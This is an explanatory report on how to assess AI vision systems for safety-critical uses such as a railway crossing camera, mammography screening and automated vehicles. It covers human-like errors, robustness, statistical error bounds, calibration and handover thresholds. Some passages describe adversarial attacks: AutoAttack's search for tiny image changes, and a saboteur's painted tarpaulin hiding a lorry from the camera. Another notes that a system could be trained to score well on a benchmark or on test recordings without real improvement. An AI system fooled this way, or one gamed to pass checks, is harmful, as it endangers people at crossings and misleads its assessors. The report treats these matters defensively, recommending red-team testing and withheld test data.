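Greater accuracy did not reliably make the networks more human-like. Networks that did better on ordinary photographs had higher κ with people on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or the shape-and-texture pictures. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks were less consistent with people, but that comparison used only two human observers, and people and networks were right about 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare.

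A follow-up in 2021 tested 52 networks on 17 kinds of altered picture. The network with the most human-like score had learned from images paired with written captions. Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the results and confirmed that people resembled one another more than the networks resembled people. The networks' ranking was much less certain, because every network's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public ranking that uses the same human data, any of the top ten networks could have been the second most human-like. If a supplier claims that its system is more human-like than a competitor's, an assessor should ask for the confidence intervals.

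People and networks can make different mistakes even when the networks have learned from human labels. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as "frog" and "truck", each with three labels from human annotators. The researchers trained thirteen networks on 40,000 of the photographs, using methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, and tested them on another 10,000. The three sets of human labels were right 82% to 83% of the time and the networks 84.5% to 90%, but the networks' mistakes formed a different pattern from the annotators'.

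Liu and colleagues also found that photographs people were slow to label, or disagreed about, were hard for the networks too. But photographs on which the networks had little confidence were often easy for people, whose accuracy hardly varied with the networks' confidence.

The experiment also tested whether a person and a machine work better together when they make different errors. One network was right on 84.96% of the photographs and one set of human labels on 81.88%, but at least one of the two was right on 95.82%. Both were wrong on the other 4.18%, compared with 2.7% if their errors had been independent. Those figures imply a κ of only about 0.1. When the network was paired with a second network instead, at least one was right on only 92.34% of the photographs, even though the second network was much more accurate than the human labels, at 89.95%.

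Nobody can get all of that benefit in practice, because it requires knowing which of the two is right. Liu and colleagues tried a simple rule: use the human label whenever the network had low confidence. This rule raised the network's accuracy by about 5 points, to 90%, while the best partner network added about 2.4 points.

These results come from one collection of photographs, and the annotators' 18% error rate may reflect carelessness as well as differences in how they see. Random slips would lower the agreement between people and networks without reflecting any difference in perception. The labels also conflicted with one another fairly often, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is specific to machines.

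### Four levels of difficulty

Most comparisons before 2026 averaged results over mild and severe distortions. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that this can hide large changes in how human-like a network is. They ranked distortions by how much each reduced human accuracy, because a setting of 5 on a blurring program is not comparable to a setting of 5 on a noise program. They took human accuracy from the 2021 follow-up, in which four people classified the pictures in each condition.

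To place a distortion on the scale, they converted each person's accuracy *a* to ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)), which spreads out values close to 100%. They averaged the converted values, subtracted the average for undistorted pictures (2.14), and divided by the standard deviation for those pictures (0.28). A distortion that reduced everybody's accuracy to 70% would score (0.85 − 2.14) ÷ 0.28 ≈ −4.6. They then used a statistical procedure to sort the scores into four groups, or regimes.

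Xu and colleagues tested 31 models from three families. Convolutional networks build up an image from small neighbouring regions, and vision transformers divide it into patches and relate each patch to all the others. Vision-language models learn from images together with text. The order of the families changed with the difficulty:

| Regime | People's performance | Which families' errors were most like people's |
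|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as good as on undistorted pictures | Too few errors for a useful comparison |
| Near | Moderately worse | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
| Far | Much worse, but better than guessing | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
| Extreme | No better than guessing | Left out, because people no longer agree with one another |

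The human-likeness standard assumes that a system's resemblance to people will last beyond the tested images, and the convolutional networks are the most important case for that assumption. They were among the most human-like models in the near regime, but their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under blur and visual noise in the far regime. An assessor who had tested them only on mild distortions would have wrongly expected them to stay human-like under stronger ones. The vision-language models remained relatively human-like in both regimes, so the assumption holds better for some designs than for others, but finding out which ones required testing on the harder images.

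People do not agree perfectly with one another, so Xu and colleagues divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same pictures. A model that scored 0.3 where two people typically scored 0.5 would have a ratio of 0.6. They conclude that, overall, no model comes close to agreeing with people as much as people agree with one another. In the near regime, however, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions often make one thing look like another, such as a dog that now looks like a wolf, and that this misleads people and models in the same way. Models in that regime still failed on different pictures more often than people did.

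The comparison between model families is more convincing than the rank of any single model, because it uses several models of each type. But Klein and colleagues had analysed the same human data, so the two papers are not independent evidence of a gap between people and machines. The images show 16 familiar categories under artificial distortions, so they poorly represent unusual road scenes such as a truck being towed backwards or police directing traffic.

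Xu and colleagues also claim that a model with human-like errors is more predictable in use and that its failures are more acceptable. Their experiment did not test this, which would require showing people a system's past mistakes and then asking them to predict or catch new ones.

### Whether more human-like systems are more robust

Several findings suggest that more human-like vision systems also tend to perform better on unfamiliar images. Before a network chooses a label, it converts the image into a list of numbers called a representation. A network's representations are aligned with people's if, roughly, it treats the same images as similar. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found that this alignment supports few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a handful of labelled examples. More aligned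 models also performed better under distribution shift and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because networks get them wrong.

The caption-trained network that led the 2021 ranking of human-likeness also did much better than the others on sketches and on pictures with altered textures. Classifiers built from image-generating models also make errors much like people's, and they are nearly as accurate as people on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

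All of this evidence is correlational. Training a network on many more images, or on more varied ones, may make it both more human-like and more robust. If so, making a network more human-like by some other method would not necessarily make it more robust. The correlation also depends on what "robust" means.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) examined how 118 models respond to deliberate attempts to fool them. The researchers took each model's scores on the 106 tests in Brain-Score. Some of these tests compare networks with recordings from primate brains, some compare them with human behaviour, and a third group, the engineering tests, measures performance on distorted or unfamiliar pictures. The researchers then attacked each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four programs that search for tiny changes to an image that will produce a wrong answer.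 They allowed each pixel's colour values to change by at most a quarter, a half or one step on a 255-step scale.

The average scores were weak predictors of how well models withstood the attacks. Similarity to brain recordings accounted for at most 13% of the variation, and similarity to human behaviour accounted for 7.1%, and only for the weakest attack. On many individual behavioural tests, the models that behaved more like people tended to be easier to fool with the stronger attacks. The engineering tests were the best predictors, accounting for up to 27% of the variation. That is still modest, but it slightly favours measured performance over human-likeness as a guide to robustness.

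A few tests predicted robustness much better than the averages did, including tests of whether a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict, and comparisons with how early visual areas of the brain respond to textures. Particular human-like traits may therefore matter even if overall resemblance does not. But Hoak and colleagues calculated 318 correlations (106 tests at three attack strengths), and the strongest of so many are likely to be somewhat weaker in a new set of models.

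Conversely, a robust network need not categorise images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained adversarially, meaning that engineers alter the training images to fool the network and teach it to give the right answer anyway. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two such networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network might be sure that a picture showed a lion and the other that it showed a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels, with ten people judging each picture.

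Each of the four networks agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time, about chance level, on pictures made so that it and another network would disagree. The majority answer among the other people who saw a picture matched a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only about half the time.

The method could have produced a different result. Searching for disagreement between the two networks guaranteed only that one of them would disagree with people, so the other could still have matched them. The researchers checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one network's predictions, and that network scored 86% to 88%.

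Pictures designed to expose a particular network's weaknesses still exaggerate how often it would disagree with people in normal use. Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust networks were not detectably more human-like. Reznik and colleagues concede that people may have individual weaknesses of the same kind, which nobody has found because they are hard to search for in a person.

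### Training for human-likeness

To test whether human-likeness causes robustness, researchers have to change how human-like a network is and measure the effect on its robustness. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained existing networks further to bring their representations closer to people's. They compared the networks before and after this training on eight few-shot tasks, which supplied only one or ten labelled examples per category. Comparing a network with an earlier version of itself removes many of the differences in design and original training data that complicate comparisons between models.

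Muttenthaler and colleagues note that making a network's representations more like people's can work better than methods designed specifically for few-shot learning. Xu and colleagues cite the work as evidence that alignment improves robustness. This is better evidence for the human-likeness standard than any correlation, but it concerns representations and does not show that training a network to copy people's errors would have the same effect.

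Even comparing a network before and after alignment can mislead, because the network has also had extra training. Suppose, in an invented example, that a network gets 60% of unfamiliar pictures right, and 66% after training on human judgements of which images are similar. If a copy trained the same way on randomly shuffled judgements reached 65%, the human judgements would account for only one of the six points. If the copy stayed at 60%, the human judgements could account for all six. An assessor told that alignment made a system more robust should ask what the researchers compared it with.

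The evidence on attacks is mixed. Hoak and colleagues describe an earlier method that trained networks with recordings of brain activity and made them more human-like and more robust. But they also had to drop seven networks whose first stage imitated the brain's first visual area, because AutoAttack could not run on them. Such attacks calculate which small change to an image would do the most harm, and these networks altered or hid the information needed for that calculation. Earlier research had found this design unusually robust. Hoak and colleagues suspect that research overestimated the benefit, since its attacks may have been unsuited to these networks.

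Few-shot learning is also only loosely related to safety. A network that can learn a new category from ten examples helps an engineer who knows the category exists and has those examples, but the railway's problem was a lorry that nobody had thought to test. A better experiment for an assessor would train two systems that differ only in how human-like they are, then count how often each misses obstacles that neither saw in training.

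### What an assessor can conclude from a score

High error consistency, measured on enough difficult images, shows that the system tends to fail where people fail on images of that kind. Staff can then use their own sense of what is hard to see as a rough guide to when to step in, but they should also expect to catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

Similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a system and a person use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two computer programs that sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result. Strategies that agree on mildly blurred pictures can also differ when the blur gets worse, as happened with the convolutional networks. The assessor should therefore measure κ separately at each level of difficulty expected in use. Outside the range she measured, she has no more reason to rely on κ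 than on any other test result.

A high score is also weaker evidence if the supplier trained the system to achieve it. The 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues suggests using the new measures as an additional training target. A network could learn to reproduce human errors on a familiar benchmark without becoming more human-like elsewhere, and it might get more answers wrong in doing so. The assessor could test for the first problem with images the supplier has not seen, and for the second by checking whether accuracy fell.

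Before counting a low score against a system, an assessor needs to check whether the confidence interval is so wide that the true value could be high, and whether the system is simply more accurate than the people in the comparison. If neither explains the score, human intuition is a poor guide to where this system will fail, and the assessor needs to search for its weaknesses in other ways. A low score does not mean that the system fails often. In the example of 1,000 photographs, a system that makes exactly 100 errors could have a κ of 0 or 0.44.

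The photographs that the system got wrong and the person got right are more useful than the score. In that example there are 50, and the assessor can look through them. If 40 show lorries in daylight, she has found a class of obstacle that the railway can stage at the crossing and count.

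## Establishing an error rate that can be relied on

Staging lorries at the crossing and counting the misses is useful only if the railway has already defined a miss and decided how many it can accept.

### Defining the error

An assessor should count trains, not pictures, because the harmful error is a "clear" signal to a train with an obstacle in its path. A camera may photograph a stuck lorry twenty times before the next train. If the system misses the lorry in one picture but reports it in the other nineteen, the train stops and no one is harmed. The assessor should also settle which objects count as obstacles before anyone sees the results. A child obviously does and a plastic bag doesn't, but a railway could argue that a fallen branch doesn't count after the system has missed one. She also has to fix the confidence score at which the system reports an obstacle, because a lower threshold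 reduces misses but stops more trains unnecessarily.

The definition can change the measured rate a great deal. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, led by Google researchers, of a Google system that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to screen women for breast cancer. The study used images from 115,973 women in the UK. Of the women who turned out to have cancer within 39 months, the system had flagged 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%. When the researchers counted only cancers that the screening had found, the system's figure rose to 91.3%. This count leaves out every cancer the human readers overlooked, so it cannot show whether the system overlooks the same ones. A log of the obstacles that the crossing's staff have seen would likewise leave out any they missed.

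The longer count has the opposite problem, because some of those cancers were not visible at screening. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one. Three radiologists reviewed the screening images, knowing where each tumour had later appeared. They found obvious signs in 8 cases and nothing that would have justified recalling the woman in 19. Nobody could expect a reader to catch those 19, so 100% is not a realistic target on the longer count. That count is still a fair way to compare two readers of the same images.

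### Choosing an acceptable rate

Suppose the railway plans to install the camera at 1,000 crossings like this one, which together have 100,000 obstacles a year, and will accept at most ten misses a year in total. The acceptable miss rate is then 1 in 10,000. The staff miss 2 in 100, which would be 2,000 obstacles a year across the same crossings. A system that missed 1 in 100 would fall short of the target, but rejecting it and keeping the staff would result in twice as many misses. An absolute target therefore needs to be accompanied by a comparison with whatever the system would replace. The rules for automated vehicles rely mainly on that comparison.

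The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, Parliament still has to approve the final version.

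The department considers a careful and competent driver safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Crash statistics for all drivers are therefore too easy a benchmark. Under the draft, any comparison should use drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, in similar places and circumstances. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought this standard was too low for machines that never tire. Industry replied that nobody has defined a higher one or can measure it.

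International rules also compare automated cars with human drivers. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car should avoid the collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid. Its guidance uses a simple model of this driver, who starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising the danger. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a broader regulation for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, the draft relied less on pass/fail tests than on monitoring, audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, and a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

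Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to keep it throughout their use, but it does not use a human benchmark. Their makers must also state the accuracy in the instructions. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act leaves road vehicles largely to separate approval laws.

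None of these rules requires human-like errors. The closest is a British draft principle that vehicles should behave "in a way other road users understand", which covers behaviour such as signalling before a turn, not which objects the car fails to see. The department even expects some of automated vehicles' behaviour to "look and feel different to a human". Another draft principle requires vehicles to respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. A car that stopped following a police officer's signal when traffic hid the officer would violate this principle, even if a person might have made the same mistake.

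British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of behaviours for automated vehicles. The department reasons that vehicles that behave carefully and competently will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That inference is weaker for a vision system than for a learner driver, because the examiner cannot assume that the system has ordinary human sight.

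The department decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether a fleet has met it.

### The rule of three

The amount of evidence needed is easiest to calculate for a system that makes no errors in its test. Suppose the crossing system's true miss rate is *p* and that a miss on one obstacle makes a miss on another no more likely. It catches any one obstacle with probability 1 − *p*, so it catches all of *n* obstacles with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

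(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3% after 100 obstacles without a miss. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, the system has to catch 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 obstacles in a row. At 100 obstacles a year per crossing, that takes 300 years at one crossing or one year at 300 crossings. The 99,900 checks a year in which the track is clear don't count toward the 30,000, because a miss is possible only when an obstacle is present.

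The bound means that any system with a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a record, not that this system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

If the system misses something during the test, the railway needs more cases:

| Misses in the test | 95% upper bound | Obstacles needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 | Crossing-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 30,000 | 300 |
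| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 47,000 | 470 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 63,000 | 630 |

The railway must choose the length of the test in advance. If it extended the test after every miss until the measured rate was low enough, a bad system would get several chances to pass. A good system can also fail. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 30,000 obstacles. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 585,000.

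The same arithmetic weakens the earlier comparison, in which the system missed one obstacle in a year and the staff missed two. One miss in 100 gives an upper bound of about 4.7%, so the system could easily be worse than the staff's 2%. To show that it is better than 2%, it would have to catch 150 obstacles without a miss, which would take a year and a half. Even so, showing that the system matches people is much easier than showing an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

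Establishing a reliable error rate on roads still takes a lot of driving. The average human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have had roughly one serious crash every 4.7 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was safer than they are, and even further to show that it was safer than careful drivers. A small British pilot scheme could not cover that distance in a year or two.

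### Sampling the conditions of use

The upper bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Waiting for obstacles to turn up gives the right mix of cases but takes too long. Staging them is faster, but the tester chooses the mix and has to correct for it. Suppose the railway stages 500 obstacles in fog, 500 lorries in daylight and 500 others, and the system misses 50 of the lorries and nothing else. The raw miss rate is 50 in 1,500, or 3.3%. But lorries in daylight are 4 of the crossing's 100 obstacles a year. The system misses 10% of them, so the railway should expect 0.4 misses a year, a rate of 0.4%. At the crossing beside the quarry, where 40 lorries a year get stuck, it should expect 4 misses a year from lorries alone.

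The accuracy of vision systems in mammography can vary widely between screening programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of systems working alone, using the AUC, the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen image with cancer higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The pooled AUC was about 0.89, but the likely range for a new screening programme was 0.73 to 0.96. The review concludes that a programme cannot rely on the pooled figure without testing the system on its own patients.

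In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at twelve London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used images from 2016 to set its threshold for flagging a woman. At the two screening services involved, the system flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was as high as before, so it still ranked cancers well, but the old images had been a poor guide to how many false alarms it would raise. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

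Breaking results down by subgroup can reveal such problems, but it leaves far fewer examples in each group. Suppose the railway's system catches 30,000 obstacles in a row, and 4% of them are lorries in daylight. It has then caught 1,200 such lorries, so the upper bound on its miss rate for them is 3 ÷ 1,200, or 0.25%. That is 25 times the limit the railway thought it had met. For a kind of obstacle that appeared only 30 times, the upper bound is about 10%.

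Even a study of more than 100,000 women can include too few cancers in some subgroups for a firm conclusion. Kelly and colleagues wanted to rule out that the system's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, was more than 5 percentage points below the first reader's in any subgroup. Two subgroups had too few cancers for them to do this. The first was women of mixed ethnicity, for whom the system's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. This group had 1,132 women, who would have had about 20 cancers at the study's average rate. The second was women from one tenth of areas ranked by deprivation, for whom the system's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's. An assessor should therefore ask how many harmful cases each subgroup contains, as well as whether the supplier found a significant difference.

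### A trial of radiologists working with AI

The strongest evidence from mammography comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its main results. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored the images. One radiologist then read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts:

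| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ 420 in the AI group. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

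The researchers aimed to show that AI support did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. They narrowly succeeded, as the rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which is more than the data can support, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

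The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Some of these might never have made the women ill, in which case finding them raised sensitivity without benefiting anyone. The improvement appeared in invasive cancers and not in the earliest, non-invasive kind, which makes this less likely. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question.

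In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist looked at every image alongside the AI, so a person still had a chance to catch an obvious cancer that the system had given a low score. The trial therefore supports using AI together with radiologists, and Gommers has said that it does not support replacing them. It was also limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

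### Which cancers people and systems miss

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a commercial system on old images from Norway's screening programme. They calculated what would have happened if the system had cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores and no radiologist had read them. It would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening had found, and overall sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%.

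Two radiologists had independently rated 12 of those 107 cancers as at least moderately suspicious, yet the system put the images among the safest 70%. These cases are mammography's closest equivalent to the lorry in daylight. Twelve in a million examinations is a low rate, but the existing arrangement caught the cancer in all twelve women.

People also miss cancers that look obvious afterwards. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers missed by an AI system with 11 missed by human readers. The median size was 9 mm for the system's misses and 21 mm for the readers' misses. Fourteen radiologists then examined all 26 cases without knowing who had missed which. They saw no lesion in 29% of their readings of the system's misses and 16% of their readings of the human misses. They judged cancer "very likely"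 in 19.5% of readings of the system's misses and 32.5% of readings of the human misses. In this sample, the system tended to miss small, faint cancers that people also find hard, while people tended to overlook or dismiss larger ones.

The way the researchers selected the cases makes it risky to generalise from them. Ten of the 11 human misses came from a single centre, in Padua, and the researchers could not explain why. Their published definition counted a cancer as missed by people if even one reader missed it, whether or not other readers caught it. They started with 34 cases but lost six to corrupted data and dropped two because they could not tell which breast had the cancer. The original readers had also worked through collections in which at least 15% of examinations showed cancer, compared with about 0.5% in ordinary screening, and had recalled 43% of the women. Readers who expect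 so many cancers may not make the same mistakes as readers in ordinary screening. The comparison did not include cancers that both the readers and the system missed.

The larger UK study supports the idea that people and systems catch different cancers. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with Google's system. Together, the person and the system found 231 cancers that two people had missed, but missed 40 that two people had found. The system's advantage over the first reader was greatest for tumours of 20 to 30 mm, about the size of the cancers that people missed in the smaller study. Thirty-five of the 40 missed cancers were high-risk, so these errors matter. But rejecting the system because its errors differed from human errors would have left the 231 cancers undetected.

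Moshina and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different system. It marked the right place in 5 of the 8 interval cancers that radiologists had overlooked despite obvious signs, but in only 1 of the 19 with nothing for a radiologist to see. A mark on an image that looks normal may not persuade a radiologist to recall the woman, so the system's contribution depends partly on whether radiologists believe it.

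### How a measured rate can fail

A system can miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 obstacles and still miss every obstacle of some rare kind. If people in wheelchairs made up 1 in 20,000 obstacles, a system that never detected them could still meet the railway's limit. The British draft principles address this problem by asking that automated vehicles not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users.

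The assessor can check wheelchairs because she can think of them, but it is harder to check hidden subgroups, which nobody has thought to separate. In the UK mammography study, the system performed about equally well on machines from three manufacturers. But when the researchers separated two models from the same manufacturer, they found that the system flagged 10.9% of women on the newer model and 6.3% on the older. The newer model supplied only 4,692 of the images, so it hardly affected the average. A hospital that had just bought that model would have had many more false alarms than the overall figure suggested. An assessor can look for such groups by sorting results by every recorded detail, such as camera model, site, hour and weather, and by examining the individual misses for anything they share. If she tries twenty ways of dividing the results, though, she has about a 64% chance of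 finding at least one "significant" difference by luck alone, assuming independent tests at the usual 5% level, so she should confirm any suspicious group with new cases.

The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent. Suppose a supplier presents 30,000 pictures without a miss, but they show only 1,500 obstacles, photographed 20 times each. If the system gets either all or none of the pictures of an obstacle right, the supplier has only 1,500 cases, and the upper bound is 0.2%, 20 times what the supplier claims. Testing at 300 crossings for a year does not make the cases fully independent either, because all 300 go through the same winter. If the system fails in a kind of snowstorm that comes once in ten years, the test will probably not include one, and when it comes, many crossings may fail on the same night. Three hundred members of staff would also struggle in the snow, but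 unlike 300 copies of the same program, they would not all share one fault.

A measured error rate applies only to one version of the software at one threshold. The MASAI trial used version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara, according to Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026). Moshina and colleagues, whose paper appeared about six months after the trial's results, used version 2.1.0-A. The newer version may well be better, but the trial did not test it. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Bennett Jones, 2026) reports that the new UN framework does not allow automated driving to rely on software that modifies itself as it drives, so the version on the road at least stays the same until someone deliberately changes it.

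The railway cannot repeat 300 crossing-years of testing for every update, but it can keep recordings from the first test and run the new version on them within hours. The supplier must not have access to the recordings, or its engineers could adjust the system to do well on them.

An attacker can make the measured error rate irrelevant, because it covers only obstacles that nobody designed to fool the camera. A saboteur who finds one painted tarpaulin that hides a lorry from the system can use it repeatedly at every crossing that runs the same software, even if the system misses only 1 in 10,000 ordinary obstacles. Testing more ordinary obstacles would not help, because the saboteur can try thousands of designs on his own copy of the software. Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats images designed to cause mistakes as a security matter. The assessor needs a separate test in which skilled people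 try to fool the system with the means a real attacker would have, then report what worked and how long it took. Their success rate cannot be added to the ordinary miss rate, because nobody knows how often such attacks will happen. The railway can make attacks harder by adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar, because paint that fools a camera is unlikely to hide a lorry from radar.

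## Checking confidence scores and handing over doubtful cases

Even a well-measured error rate does not show which answers to doubt. Suppose a crossing system is wrong in 10 of 1,000 checks. If all ten wrong answers have confidence scores near 0.5, staff can catch them by looking at a few doubtful pictures, but if the scores are all 0.99, staff would have to look at nearly every picture.

When the system fails on pictures that people find easy, staff cannot rely on their own sense of which pictures are hard. They could instead use a trustworthy confidence score, which would identify the pictures that are hard for the system.

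### Calculating calibration error

A single answer cannot show whether a score of 0.8 was justified. The assessor has to group answers with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that were right. Here are invented results for 1,000 pictures:

| Scores | Answers | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
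| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.034

This system is overconfident, since its scores are higher than its accuracy in every group. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes a stricter measure for high-risk uses, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group. Here that gap is 0.10.

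A low calibration error does not make the scores useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a system can be perfectly calibrated by giving every case the same probabilities, matching how often each answer is correct overall. If the crossing is clear 99.9% of the time, a system that always reported "clear" with a score of 0.999 would be perfectly calibrated and still miss every obstacle. The assessor therefore also needs to know how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is an AUC, as in mammography, but here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

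### Temperature scaling

A network's last step turns raw numbers, one for each label, into scores that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their total. If the raw numbers are 4 for "clear" and 1 for "obstacle", the score for "clear" is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7) ≈ 0.95.

Temperature scaling divides each raw number by the same constant, the temperature *T*, before this step. With *T* = 2 they become 2 and 0.5, and the score for "clear" falls to 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 1.6) ≈ 0.82. A temperature below 1 raises the top score. The answer stays the same because dividing by *T* does not change which raw number is largest.

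To choose *T*, engineers take labelled images that the network did not see in training and calculate a penalty for each, −ln(score of the true label). A score of 0.5 for the true label gives a penalty of 0.7, while a score of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. They keep the value of *T* with the lowest average penalty.

In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling worked very well on the networks of the time, reducing the calibration error of one 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. They suggest that such networks were overconfident because, once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by raising its scores. Some newer networks are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, which correctly labelled 86.2% of a standard set of photographs, was more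 accurate than its scores implied. Temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016.

For a system with only two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change how images rank by confidence. If the railway hands over the least confident 1% of images, it will hand over the same ones with or without temperature scaling. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling improved calibration but did not bring the system closer to the ideal of handing over its wrong answers first.

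### Choosing a handover threshold

A higher threshold hands over more cases and leaves fewer errors among the rest. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured this with a network that sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories and got 708 of them wrong:

| Answers accepted | Photographs handed over | Errors among accepted answers | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 708 | 7.08% |
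| 90% | 1,000 | 283 | 3.14% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 98 | 1.23% |
| 70% | 3,000 | 43 | 0.61% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% |

Handing over the first 1,000 photographs removes 425 errors from the accepted answers. Increasing the number handed over from 3,000 to 5,000 removes only 35 more, and eight errors remain in the half the network was most confident about.

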